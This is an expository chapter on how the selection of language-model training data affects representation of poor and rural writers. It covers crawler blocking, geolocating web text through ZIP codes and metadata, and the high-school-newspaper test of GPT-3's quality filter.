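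Many publishers now ask AI companies not to crawl their sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check and found that 34.2% disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. The rate was 55.4% for outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% for those rated low. Blocking also varied with politics, from 58% of neutral outlets to 4.1% of right-leaning ones. If crawlers comply, blocking removes a larger share of reliable news than of unreliable news.

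These ratings don't separate local papers from national ones, and a sample of rated outlets probably contains few small weeklies. Some small papers may leave AI crawlers unblocked because the owner, who also sells the advertising, has never heard of robots.txt, while others may block every AI crawler because they belong to a chain that set one rule for all its sites.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), a study of what happens when developers respect such opt-outs, lists the 50 largest sites that its filtering removed. Ten are news sites, including the BBC, the New York Times and the Houston Chronicle's site, and together they had about one billion tokens. Nine medical sites on the list had about ten times as much text. A county weekly would be too small to make the list even if it had opted out, so the list can't show how often small papers opt out.

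If national outlets do block crawlers more often than local ones, local news will make up a larger share of the remaining news. Suppose a corpus has 100 million tokens of news, 10 million of them local, and blocking removes half the national text and none of the local. The local share rises from 10% to about 18%, but the model still has only 10 million local tokens to learn from.

Licensing could have the opposite effect. OpenAI has signed agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp, among others, though such agreements can cover the display of articles in a chatbot's answers as well as training. One contract with a large publisher gives a developer an enormous archive, whereas getting the same amount of text from independent weeklies might take hundreds of contracts. According to Fischer, the ten largest newspaper owners control less than a quarter of local newspapers,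 so contracts with all ten would still leave most titles unlicensed. Ten contracts would cover much more of local commercial television, where the largest owners control 75% of newsrooms, but a lot of what those newsrooms produce is speech and video.

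## Tracing text to places and incomes with ZIP codes and other metadata

Hardly any web pages state the writer's income, and most give no street address, though a county weekly's website usually does. Researchers who want a representation ratio for poor or rural people therefore rely on *metadata*, the information attached to a document, such as its web address or its publisher's name. They use it to find a location, then assume that location's census figures describe the writer.

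### Linking an article to census figures

Gururangan and colleagues traced articles from American high school newspapers to ZIP codes, the five-digit American postal codes, to test a quality filter. They started with 2,483 schools whose newspapers used the same website template, and collected 1.95 million articles. They looked up each school's ZIP code on Google Maps. They kept only high school articles from 2010 to 2019, and dropped photo and video pages and schools with fewer than 100 articles. That left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools in 1,329 ZIP codes.

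They then matched each ZIP code to two census figures, the median home value and the percentage of adults with a college degree. They took the percentage of people living in rural areas from county-level data and the number of students from a federal database of schools. They replaced missing figures with the median for the ZIP code, county or state. Finally, they averaged the filter's scores for each newspaper. This gave each school one score alongside these figures, so the team could fit a regression to see whether scores rose with home values.

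The table has no data on the individual students who wrote the articles. The son of a motel cleaner and the daughter of a surgeon are assigned the same home value if they go to the same school. The dates also differ, since the census figures are from 2020 and an article could be ten years older. If homes in a ZIP code became much more expensive over the decade, the students who wrote at the start of it look richer than they were.

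### ZIP codes, tabulation areas and rural codes

The Postal Service introduced ZIP codes in 1963 to handle mail. Each one is a set of addresses on delivery routes, or sometimes a single large building, rather than an area on a map. The U.S. Census Bureau's *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs)* explains how the Bureau turns them into areas. The Bureau gives each census block, its smallest unit, the ZIP code that most of the block's addresses use. If 35 homes on a block have one ZIP code and 25 have another, all 60 count towards the first.

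Home values "for a ZIP code" are therefore figures for a tabulation area. According to *How can I find data for ZIP Codes on data.census.gov?* from the U.S. Census Bureau, the Bureau does publish economic data for postal ZIP codes. A researcher who combines the two kinds of data is matching slightly different areas that share a five-digit code.

Some valid ZIP codes have no tabulation area. A small-town newspaper that gives only a post office box may have a ZIP code with no residents, so a researcher has to use the surrounding area's figures or drop the newspaper. If such newspapers are mostly rural, dropping them would make rural text look scarcer than it is.

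For rurality, many researchers use the codes in the USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural-Urban Commuting Area Codes*, known as RUCA codes. The service created them because most counties contain both rural and urban residents. It works with census tracts, which have about 4,000 people each, and classifies them by the size of the local urban area and by where residents commute to work:

- Codes 1, 4 and 7 are the cores of large urban areas (50,000 people or more), medium ones (10,000 to 49,999) and small towns.
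- Codes 2, 5 and 8 are mostly tracts outside those cores whose largest commuting flow goes to one of them and includes at least 30% of commuters. For codes 3, 6 and 9 it is 10% to 30%.
- Code 10 is for rural tracts without such a link.

The USDA Economic Research Service also publishes a version of its codes for ZIP codes, which gives each ZIP code the code that covers the largest share of its residents. Suppose 40% of a ZIP code's residents live in rural tracts (code 10), 35% in a small town (code 7), and 25% in tracts that commute to it (code 8). The ZIP code gets a 10, although most of its residents live in the town or in tracts tied to it. In thinly populated areas, a single tract can be as large as a county, and one community can change the code for the whole tract. The service also notes that the codes distinguish between sizes of urban core but group all rural tracts together, so they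 can't separate ordinary farmland from very remote places.

### Finding a location

A publisher's address can identify a ZIP code, but few documents include one, and a newspaper chain may give its head office's address. Two projects have tried to locate ordinary web text on a much larger scale. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.3 million English-language websites that have an "about" page, mainly to find out which sites data filters remove. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) used web addresses to label the documents in FineWeb and its multilingual companion by location.

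| Method | Finest location | Coverage | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's address | Street | Rare | Writers may live elsewhere |
| Country domain, such as .uk | Country | 10.38% of sites with "about" pages | Many sites use .com |
| Place names on "about" pages | Town | 63.2% of the same sites (at least a country) | Pages mention places their owners don't live in |
| Several clues in the web address | Country | 25.61% of 30.9 billion documents | Address may not reflect who wrote the page |
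| Geotag on a social media post | Coordinates | Small share of posts | More common in cities |

Lucy and colleagues used a *geoparser*, a program that finds place names in text and matches them to a database of places. It uses context to choose between places with the same name, so it matches "Alexandria, Virginia" to the United States, not Egypt. They labelled each site with the country its "about" page mentioned most often, then checked 200 pages by hand. Of the sites with a label, 79.46% came from or operated in that country. The method labelled 63.2% of all the sites, so if that rate holds for the full dataset, it correctly located about half of them.

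The team also reports an accuracy of 91%, but that figure counts a label as correct if the page really mentions a place in the country, even when the owner lives elsewhere. The 79% figure is more relevant for a representation ratio.

Finding the right town is harder than finding the right country. A page that mentions Ohio, Columbus and Cleveland has three pieces of evidence for the United States, but only one for each city. The program also missed about a quarter of the place names. Lucy and colleagues warn that it may depend on standard capitalisation. If so, it would miss more of the places named by people who write informally, who might well have less education. Three-quarters of the sites belong to organisations, and an organisation's location is weak evidence about the employee who wrote the page.

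Al Ghussin and colleagues matched web pages to countries by their addresses, without using the text. They built a table of 1.3 million web domains and parts of domains, each with its most likely country, using evidence such as country domains, folders named "/uk/" and the language settings of sampled pages. For addresses that weren't in the table, they used other hints in the address or its country domain, except for domains like .tv and .io, which companies use worldwide. Web addresses contain useful geographic information. *MAPLE* (2026) gave models metadata along with each training document and tested each kind separately. The address alone was nearly as useful as the full metadata, and adding country or continent labels changed little.

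The labels are hard to check because nobody has a list of the correct locations. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), which locates images from the place names in their captions, has the same problem and describes labelling by hand as prohibitively expensive. Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore compared their labels with two other clues, the server's location and the country specified in the page's formatting code. They took samples of 1,000 web addresses at each level of confidence.

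| Confidence in the label | Agrees with declared country | Agrees with server location | All three differ | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 41.4% | 21.9% | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| Medium | 16.1% | 19.8% | 19.0% | 3.6% |
| Low | 9.6% | 17.1% | 22.6% | 3.8% |
| Not in the table (country domain or hint only) | 17.1% | 37.8% | 33.2% | 9.3% |

These low rates aren't error rates, because a label can be right when the other clues are wrong. For example, a Kenyan newspaper may rent a server in Germany and use a website template that sets the language to American English, and both clues would then point to the wrong country. The declared country agrees with the label more often when confidence is higher, which suggests that the confidence levels are informative. Even so, Al Ghussin and colleagues say that the labels don't show where authors live and recommend against using the weaker ones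 for claims about people.

The method also works less well for English. An earlier version of the dataset, which had only a sample of the English text, had labels for 55% of its documents. The difference between the two versions suggests that only 19% of the English documents added later got a label. The main reason is probably that most American sites use .com. British English is the largest group in the labelled data, with 1.33 billion documents, but Britain is unlikely to have written more of the English web than the United States. In the "about" page data, American sites outnumber British ones by 3.0 million to 803,000.

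One of the project's main findings is that the amount of text differs more than a hundredfold between world regions, but some of that spread could come from differences in how often sites use a country domain. Some of the text may not be local, either. Al Ghussin and colleagues analysed 5,954 combinations of language and country in more detail, and in 34% of them a single domain supplied more than half of the sampled documents. In 83 combinations, one domain supplied all the sampled documents, and it was typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine-translated pages.

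Geotagged posts carry the coordinates of the phone that sent them, so they can be matched directly to a census tract. But few people turn geotagging on, and geotagged posts come disproportionately from cities. A count of them would therefore show a rural shortfall even if rural people posted as much as everyone else. The coordinates also show where the phone was, not where its owner lives, so someone who lives on a farm but posts from an office in the city counts as urban.

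With all these methods, the documents without a location could greatly change the result. Suppose a method locates a quarter of a corpus and finds that 8% of the located text is rural. The rural share of the whole corpus could then be anywhere from 2%, if none of the remaining text is rural, to 77%, if all of it is. If rural residents make up 20% of the population, their representation ratio could be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.9. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the unlocated documents.

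### Ecological inference

*Ecological inference* means drawing conclusions about individuals from averages for the area they live in. Suppose that 20% of adults in a ZIP code have degrees, and that 200 of the 1,000 students at its high school come from graduate families. If 12% of those students join the newspaper and 2% of the others do, the paper has 24 writers from graduate families and 16 from other families. Graduate families then account for 60% of the writers, but the ZIP code figure attached to every article is still 20%. In a ZIP code where 60% of adults have degrees and 600 of the 1,000 students come from graduate families, the same joining rates give 72 writers from graduate families and 8 from other families, so the share is 90%.

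| Invented example | First ZIP code | Second ZIP code |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with degrees (the census figure) | 20% | 60% |
| Writers from graduate families | 60% | 90% |
| True ratio for students from other families | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ratio if writers match the area average | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If a researcher assumes that writers are typical of their ZIP code, each group's share of the writers there will always equal its share of the residents. Area figures can therefore show inequality between ZIP codes but not within one. If people with more education write more wherever they live, as the surveys of blogging suggest, area figures make less educated people look better represented than they are.

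Comparisons between areas can underestimate or overestimate the difference between families. Suppose a filter scores articles by graduates' children 10 points higher than other articles. The share of such writers differs by 30 percentage points between the two newspapers, so their average scores differ by 3 points. But the researcher divides those 3 points by the difference in the areas' degree rates, which is 40 percentage points, and gets an estimate of 7.5 points, which is too low. Now suppose the second school also pays a teacher to edit every article, which adds 5 points to each of its scores. The newspapers' averages then differ by 8 points, and the researcher's estimate becomes 20, twice the true figure.

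These problems don't affect claims that are only about areas. If a filter removes more text from poor ZIP codes, those places lose more text regardless of which residents wrote it. But this doesn't show that the filter removes more text by poor people, because residents who aren't poor may have written the removed text.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the text in consumer complaints to a US financial regulator was written with the help of a language model. By the third quarter of 2024, the figure was 19.9% in areas with relatively few graduates and 17.4% in areas with more. People without degrees may be using the models more, but the same result could appear if the heavy users were graduates living in less educated areas. Using Rural-Urban Commuting Area (RUCA) codes, the team also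 found that the figure levelled off at 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% elsewhere. Model-assisted writing also makes it harder to trace text to places, because a complaint carries the customer's location even when a model wrote some of the words.

### Boundaries, samples and race

According to the Atlanta Regional Commission's *A child’s course in life should be determined not by the zip*, ZIP codes were drawn without regard to how many people lived in each one or how similar they were. A school in a wealthy ZIP code might take most of its students from a poorer neighboring one, and two schools in the same ZIP code can have very different budgets. If such mismatches are random, they usually understate the difference between rich and poor areas. Systematic mismatches can distort the results more. For example, if a newspaper chain lists its city headquarters as the address for all its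 rural weeklies, their text will count as urban.

The school newspaper study includes only schools that had internet access, chose one particular website template and kept their old articles online. Gururangan and colleagues think it probably misses both the poorest schools, which may have no website, and the richest, which may have their own publishing systems. Their regression used 968 of the 1,410 schools. They dropped schools they couldn't match to the federal database, schools with no enrolment figure, and schools in ZIP codes where the median home value was at or above $1 million, the cap in the census data. They expect the missing schools to follow the pattern they found, which would make the full gap between the richest and poorest schools wider than the one in their sample.

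Race is hard to separate from income in area data. American neighbourhoods are often segregated, so a ZIP code's home values and education levels tend to vary with its racial makeup. If a filter gave low scores to features of African American English, a regression that left out race could make this look like an effect of low home values. Gururangan and colleagues' main regression leaves out race, though they also ran versions that include it. Including race helps only if the sample is varied enough, for example if it has poor areas that are mostly white and wealthy areas that are mostly Black. Even then, the makeup of a school's student body may not match that of its newspaper's staff.

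### Asking people about themselves

Instead of using area figures, researchers can ask writers about their own income, education and occupation. Bassignana, Curry and Hovy (2025), in *The AI Gap*, criticise earlier research on class and language technology for relying on proxies and synthetic data. They surveyed 1,000 people from different socioeconomic backgrounds and collected 6,482 prompts that those people had written to language models.

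Because each prompt comes with information about the person who wrote it, this approach can detect differences between neighbours. But people may misreport their income, and those who agree to share their prompts may not be typical. The approach also can't be used on an existing crawl, because researchers can't survey the people who wrote 30 billion documents.

A survey could still improve the area method by measuring how far people who write online differ in education from their neighbours. Researchers would ask a few thousand of these writers for their ZIP code and education. In the invented example, the survey would show that graduates' children were six times as likely as other students to write for the paper, and researchers could use that ratio to correct the estimate for other schools.

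### The privacy cost

More precise labels would also be more intrusive. Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking authors' demographics on a large scale implies "a certain level of invasive surveillance". The writers in their own dataset were mostly minors, and the team hadn't asked for their consent, so it released scores and area figures for each school but not the articles.

The Census Bureau faces a similar problem with addresses, which the law forbids it to release. It also has to prevent what it calls "geographic subtraction". If it published total income for an area with 101 households and for an overlapping area with 100 of the same households, anyone could subtract one total from the other to find the remaining household's income. Writers of labelled text are even more exposed, because the text itself may mention their jobs, children or illnesses.

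The risk of identifying a writer is greatest in small places. A label that gives a ZIP code, an occupation and an income band might fit hundreds of people in Brooklyn, but only one in a ZIP code with 200 residents. Rural writers would give up more privacy than urban ones for the same label. Country labels are much safer, but they can't show whether a writer is poor. Developers could avoid some of the risk by publishing only totals, such as the number of tokens from each county before and after filtering. These totals would be enough to calculate a representation ratio for rural areas without attaching a label to anyone's page.

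## The high school newspaper test of GPT-3's quality filter

The second premise of the argument for changing the text is that selection removes more of what some communities write. Gururangan and colleagues tested this within the United States by running high school newspaper articles through a copy of the quality filter that OpenAI built for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Articles from wealthier, better educated and more urban places scored higher. This result covers one old filter, and developers have since used many other kinds, including most of the 16 that *Data Caricatures* (2025) compares on African American Language. But few studies have linked a filter's scores to the wealth and education of the places the text came from, so much of the case for the second premise depends on this study.

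### How the filter scores a document

OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl's archive for 2016 to 2019. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that such text tended to be lower in quality than curated collections. OpenAI therefore built a filter to find the pages that most resembled those collections. The remaining text was 570 gigabytes, about 1.3% of the original.

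The filter is a *logistic regression*, a simple kind of classifier. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a document, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

**score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))**

Here x₁ measures how often the first word in the vocabulary appears in the document, w₁ is that word's weight, and b is a constant. Training finds the weights that best separate two sets of examples. OpenAI took the good examples from WebText (the pages behind popular Reddit links), Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web, and the other set from unfiltered Common Crawl. A high score means that a document's vocabulary is more typical of the good examples than of the web in general.

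Nobody had judged the Common Crawl pages to be bad. They include plenty of spam, but also recipes, club newsletters and presumably some school newspapers. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes encyclopedia articles, popular links and books from ordinary web pages, and only some of those differences are in how well the text is written.

OpenAI did not release the filter, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. They used 80 million words each from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and Books3 as examples of good text, and 240 million words from a September 2019 Common Crawl snapshot as the comparison set. Books3 is a guess, because OpenAI never said where its books came from. The rebuilt filter sorted 91.7% of the test documents into the right set. It scores text using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it can't measure whether an argument is sound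 or a fact is correct, and "The bridge opened in 1931" would get almost the same score as "The bridge opened in 1913".

### Scores by wealth, education and rurality

The team scored the 910,000 articles and averaged the scores for each of the 1,410 schools. The averages correlated with the percentage of local adults who had degrees (0.30), home values (0.27) and the percentage of the county's population in rural areas (−0.30). All three correlations are modest, and the three measures are related, because cities tend to have more graduates and more expensive homes.

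To separate these characteristics, the team fitted a regression to the 968 schools with suitable data, estimating how much the average score changes with each one when the others stay the same. The estimated score is 0.069 lower in a fully rural county than in a fully urban one, and 0.059 higher in a ZIP code where every adult has a degree than in one where no adult does. It rises by 0.010 with each doubling of home values and by 0.006 with each doubling of enrolment. Public schools scored 0.015 higher than private ones, which we would not expect if the filter simply favoured privilege. The student-teacher ratio made no clear difference.

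Two hypothetical public schools have the same number of students per teacher. One is in an expensive city neighbourhood and the other is in a poor, mostly rural county.

| | City school | Rural school | Difference × coefficient | Gap in points (score × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County population in rural areas | 0% | 80% | 0.80 × 0.069 | 5.5 |
| Adults with degrees | 60% | 15% | 0.45 × 0.059 | 2.7 |
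| Median home value | $800,000 | $100,000 | 3 doublings × 0.010 | 3.0 |
| Students | 2,000 | 500 | 2 doublings × 0.006 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | | 12.4 |

If both schools have 16 students per teacher, the regression predicts average scores of about 0.36 for the city school and 0.24 for the rural one. Rurality contributes the most to the gap, but the other three characteristics together account for more than half of it. A rural school in a wealthy area with many graduates would have a predicted score much closer to the city school's.

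### From scores to survival

How much a gap of 12 points on a scale of 100 affects a corpus depends on how the developer uses the scores to select documents. OpenAI used an unusual method that was partly random, rather than keeping every document above a fixed score. For each document, it drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the document if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. Brown and colleagues explain that they wanted mostly high-scoring documents but also some that were unlike the good examples.

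The distribution has an exponent, α, that controls how rare large numbers are, and OpenAI set it to 9. The documentation of NumPy, the software library that OpenAI used for the draw, gives the probability density of a number x as α ÷ (1 + x)^(α+1). Integrating this over all numbers above a threshold t gives (1 + t)^−α. The threshold here is 1 minus the score, so:

**chance of keeping a document = (2 − score)^−9**

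| Score | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.24 (rural school's average) | 0.6% |
| 0.36 (city school's average) | 1.2% |
| 0.50 | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 42% |
| 0.99 | 91% |

An article with a score of 0.36 is 1.9 times as likely to survive as one with a score of 0.24. In this part of the scale, each extra 0.01 raises the chance by about 5%. The invented rural group wrote 8% of a country's text and had a representation ratio of 0.4. If all its text survived at the rural school's rate and everyone else's at the city school's, its share would fall to 4.4% and its ratio to 0.22. Few real populations differ as much as these two schools. With everything else equal, an article from a fully urban county would be about 1.4 times as likely to survive as one from a fully rural county.

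These figures are illustrations, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which school articles it kept. They also treat every article as if it had its school's average score, when the articles in any one newspaper vary widely. If every article instead scored either 0.9 or 0.1, the same averages would require 32.5% of the city school's articles and 17.5% of the rural school's to score 0.9. The filter would then keep about 14% of the city articles and 8% of the rural ones. Both rates are far higher than before, though the ratio between them is still 1.8. But if only the rural school's articles were split like this, and the city school's all scored 0.36, the rural school would keep more than six times as large a share of its articles despite its lower average, so average scores alone don't show which school loses more of its text.

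The exponent is another source of uncertainty, because OpenAI chose it to suit the scores of its own classifier. The *Quality Classifier Toolkit* reports that a different reproduction of the filter kept 1.41% of Common Crawl, close to OpenAI's figure. But Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, used a similar classifier with an exponent of 8 and kept almost 7%. An exponent of 9 would have kept somewhat less, but the change is too small to explain the gap. A score of 0.36 from one copy of the filter may therefore correspond to a very different score from another.

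Pages that passed the filter also counted for less in training than the good examples did. Filtered Common Crawl made up 60% of GPT-3's training mixture, but the model went through less than half of it. It went through Wikipedia 3.4 times, so it saw an average Wikipedia passage nearly eight times as often as an average passage from the filtered pages. Any imbalance in who writes Wikipedia therefore affected GPT-3 through both the filter and the repetition.

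### What kinds of writing score well

Two of the school articles received very different scores. The filter gave 0.001 to a short profile of a graduating student who remembers a "crazy, obnoxious and silly" English class and advises younger students to drink coffee and turn in their work. It gave 0.99 to a news report about Nike's decision to build an advertising campaign around Colin Kaepernick, the American football player who protested during the national anthem. Under OpenAI's rule, the profile would have about a one in 500 chance of being kept, and the report about a nine in ten chance.

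School articles scored lower overall than professional news, and announcements scored especially low. To see what else affected the scores, Gururangan and colleagues analyzed 10,000 opinion pieces, which kept the type of article constant. They identified ten topics with a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, then estimated the effects of topic, pronouns and length in a single regression.

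| Feature of the opinion piece | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|
| About Trump, elections and politics (compared with food) | +34.6 |
| About sports | +24.6 |
| About women, the media and social issues | +19.7 |
| About music | +11.3 |
| About films | +6.2 |
| About school years and college | −3.7 |
| About holidays, dances and dress | −5.6 |
| Contains "I", "we", "you" or similar | −5.4 |
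| Twice as long | +8.8 |

Third-person pronouns made no clear difference. The topic effects are much larger than any effect in the comparison of schools. A student who writes about a presidential election gets 40 points more than one who writes equally well about the winter dance. Any large corpus also already covers national politics at length, while the dance at a particular school may appear nowhere else.

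The regression on schools does not control for topic or length, which could explain some or all of the gap between areas. If articles in rural school papers were half as long as those in urban ones, the effect of length among the opinion pieces suggests that they would score about 9 points lower. That is more than the estimated effect of living in a fully rural county. Rural papers might also carry more announcements or less about national politics. The second premise would still hold, but because of what rural students publish rather than how they write. The team already had the articles needed to compare pieces of the same topic and length.

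### Other measures of quality

A filter that removes more text from poor areas might be defensible if it reliably picked out good text. Gururangan and colleagues therefore compared the filter's scores with three kinds of human judgement.

To test whether the filter tracked factual accuracy, they scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets it rated as unreliable. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). In samples this large, that p-value implies that the share of articles below any given score differed by at most about 2 percentage points between the sets. The ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish a true story, but a filter sensitive to accuracy should still have produced a larger difference.

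The second comparison used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored much higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, probably because the travel question invites people to write about their own experiences. This matches the penalty for "I" and "we" in the school articles.

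The filter scored Pulitzer Prize-winning books very differently depending on their genre. Non-fiction and novels scored well, while poetry and plays scored lower, below even fan fiction. Some of these books came from Books3, which was one of the sources of the filter's examples of good text.

Gao trained models on text filtered by a classifier similar to GPT-3's. The classifier's only examples of good text came from OpenWebText2, a newer collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gao made six training sets of 40 gigabytes each, filtered to different degrees, trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each, and tested the models on 13 tasks. Average accuracy rose with some filtering, then fell as the filter became harsher. The harshest setting discarded 93% of documents, a smaller share than OpenAI discarded.

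Gao also measured how much of the surviving text resembled books. This share stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply, and the share resembling medical abstracts changed similarly. If the filter were selecting good writing in general, the share of book-like text should have risen as it discarded more, so the result is good evidence that a filter of this kind selects for resemblance to its examples. GPT-3's filter had books among its examples, so it probably didn't discard book-like text in the same way, but it could have discarded other kinds of text that its examples lacked. The improvement with mild filtering shows that such filters do also remove some junk.

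### Objections to the school study

The separate effects are small, as Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge. Raising a school's average score by one point takes a 14-point rise in the percentage of urban residents or a doubling of home values. But these characteristics tend to occur together, and a rule like OpenAI's turns small differences in score into larger differences in how much text is kept. The effect of a loss also depends on how much text a community has. Losing an extra 5% might matter to a community with only a few thousand pages, though it would hardly matter to one with billions of tokens.

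A related criticism is that the regression's R² is only 0.14, meaning that all the characteristics together account for 14% of the variation in schools' average scores. Predicting a school's score from its location, home values, enrolment and so on gives a typical error only about 7% smaller than guessing the overall average every time. Many rural schools must therefore outscore many urban ones. The researchers reply that the filter's only input is text, so any connection with demographics is notable. A better reply is that a low R² does not make the average difference between groups any smaller. A community's share of a corpus depends on how much of its text passes the filter in total, and this can fall even when its best articles score very highly.

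The results depend more on the choice of variables. When the team added each school's racial makeup, rurality and education kept their effects, but the effect of home values was no longer statistically significant. When it instead added the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote, both home values and rurality lost their significance. The team left politics out of its main model because it considers wealth and geography more plausible explanations for student writing than how parents vote. That is a reasonable judgement, but the data can't confirm it. The evidence is fairly good that areas that are poorer, less educated and more rural get lower scores. It is much weaker on how much each characteristic contributes, and weakest for home values.

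School newspapers are also an unusual sample of what people write. The writers are all about the same age and write for similar readers, so their articles are easier to compare than, say, farm blogs and city magazines. But the articles are amateur work about student life, and teachers may have edited some of them. The gap could be larger or smaller for text by adults, and the team warns that its findings may not apply to social media. Using a ZIP code's figures to describe the student writers also remains a problem.

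Finally, the filter may simply be detecting weaker writing. Schools in wealthy areas can often afford smaller classes and a journalism teacher, so their students may write better articles. The low correlation between the filter's scores and TOEFL grades is only limited evidence against this explanation. A score that is a poor measure of a single essay's quality can be a much better measure of the average quality of several hundred, because random errors cancel out in an average. Each school's score is an average of at least 100 articles. Nobody graded the school articles, so the study can't rule this explanation out. Teachers could test it by grading a sample without knowing where the articles came from. If the filter still scored rural articles lower than urban ones with the same grades, weaker writing could not be the whole explanation.

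If it were the explanation, the second premise would still be true, because the filter would still remove more rural text. The case for changing the filter would be weaker, since a developer has some reason to prefer well-written text. But some case would remain, because a model that people will use for everyday questions also needs to understand everyday writing. None of this shows how the filter changed GPT-3's behaviour, which is the subject of the third premise. Gururangan and colleagues had no access to the model's training data and make no claim about that effect.

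### The language ideology argument

Gururangan and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from these results using the concept of *language ideology*, which comes from the study of language in society. A language ideology is a belief, often unstated, about which ways of using language are correct or valuable, and it helps to justify the social standing of the people who use them. They cite *Language and Discrimination*, a review of research on linguistic discrimination by Craft, Wright and colleagues (2020), for this concept. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Key Concepts* distinguishes ideologies from language attitudes, which can belong to a single person. It gives the example of attitudes towards the phrase "I might could do that", whose two modal verbs are normal in parts of the American South. A manager who dislikes the phrase has a language attitude, but it becomes an ideology if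 schools, employers and publishers all treat the phrase as a sign of ignorance.

The argument that GPT-3's filter contains such an ideology has five steps.

1. **Somebody has to choose.** No one can collect a random sample of everything people write and say, so every corpus reflects decisions about what to include. This is hard to dispute. The web also contains so much spam and repeated boilerplate that even critics of filtering want to remove some of it.

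2. **OpenAI chose examples written mostly by people in relatively powerful positions.** The support for this comes from research on who edits Wikipedia, who uses Reddit, and who works in publishing and journalism. The studies that the team cites cover gender and race but say little directly about the writers' incomes. The collections also contain exceptions, such as blogs.

3. **The filter favours text from similar people.** This is what the school newspapers test. They support it for areas, with all the doubts about topics and length, but the study has no information on individual writers.

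4. **What the filter favours is not quality in any of the usual senses.** The comparisons with accuracy, exam grades and prizes support this, although the filter did agree very slightly with the examiners.

5. **No neutral standard of quality exists that could replace it.** Readers tend to trust news that agrees with their politics, English teaching has its own ideas about what counts as speaking well, and 84% of Pulitzer winners up to 2016 were white and 84% were men.

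The team concludes from these steps that calling any corpus "high quality" involves a language ideology, and that "there is no truly general-purpose corpus". People hold this ideology when they treat the filter's examples as good writing in general, perhaps without realising it. The team describes the filter's bias towards wealthy and urban areas as unintended.

The fifth step goes too far in one respect. Whether a bridge opened in 1931 does not depend on politics, even though readers' trust may. A filter that could recognise false statements could therefore claim to measure quality in a way that GPT-3's cannot. The fifth step also weakens the fourth. If exam grades and literary prizes only reflect the preferences of powerful groups, the filter's disagreement with them is a weak criticism. The two steps would be more consistent if they supported the modest claim that "quality" covers several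 different things and a developer should say which one a filter selects for.

Developers can reply that by "quality" they mean whatever makes the model better. Brown and colleagues justified their filter this way, reporting that it improved the model's predictions on a range of text unlike its training examples. This is a real standard, and it doesn't require anyone to think that rural students write badly. But the result depends on the text used for the test, which the paper does not describe. A filter that improves predictions of news and essays might make them worse for messages from people who write "I might could do that". "Might could" is probably too rare to affect a document's score much, but the filter also penalises "I", one of the most common words in everyday writing.

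## What other filters keep and remove

The school newspaper study tested one filter from 2020, but the second premise is about selection in general. A search found no repeat of the study's income or rurality test on a current filter. In their May 2026 review of the field, Ziems and colleagues still cited the original 2022 study on this point.

Repeating the school-article study with current classifiers would be fairly easy. Several of them are public, so the main work would be collecting the articles again, which Gururangan and colleagues didn't release. For now, the nearest evidence comes from studies of occupations, countries and dialect.

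### Occupations, individuals and organisations

Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on their 10.3 million websites with "about" pages. Six of the filters, including a copy of GPT-3's, measure quality, and the other four identify English. The team scored one random page from each site besides the "about" page, which they used to work out who had made the site. For personal sites, a program picked out the roles people gave themselves, such as "designer" or "mother". The team then matched several hundred occupations to US salary estimates and to survey ratings of prestige.

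The table shows how strongly an occupation's average score correlated with its prestige and with its salary. One filter uses *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and favors pages that a model trained on Wikipedia predicts well. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Quality filter | What it favours | Prestige | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of GPT-3's | Likeness to Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | 0.22 | 0.11 (n.s.) |
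| Reddit links | Likeness to Reddit-linked pages | 0.23 | 0.13 (n.s.) |
| Wikipedia references | Likeness to pages that Wikipedia cites | 0.17 | 0.11 (n.s.) |
| Wikipedia classifier | Likeness to Wikipedia | 0.23 | 0.11 (n.s.) |
| Wikipedia perplexity | Predictability to a Wikipedia model | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Gopher rules | Enough length, common words, little repetition | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.21 |

On five of the six filters, pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored significantly lower. The relationship is weak, with prestige accounting for about 3% to 5% of the variation between occupations. The results for salary are less clear. All six correlations with salary are positive, but only two are significant under the stricter threshold the team set because it made 20 comparisons. The other four would each have been significant if tested alone, so the results aren't evidence that salary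 has no effect.

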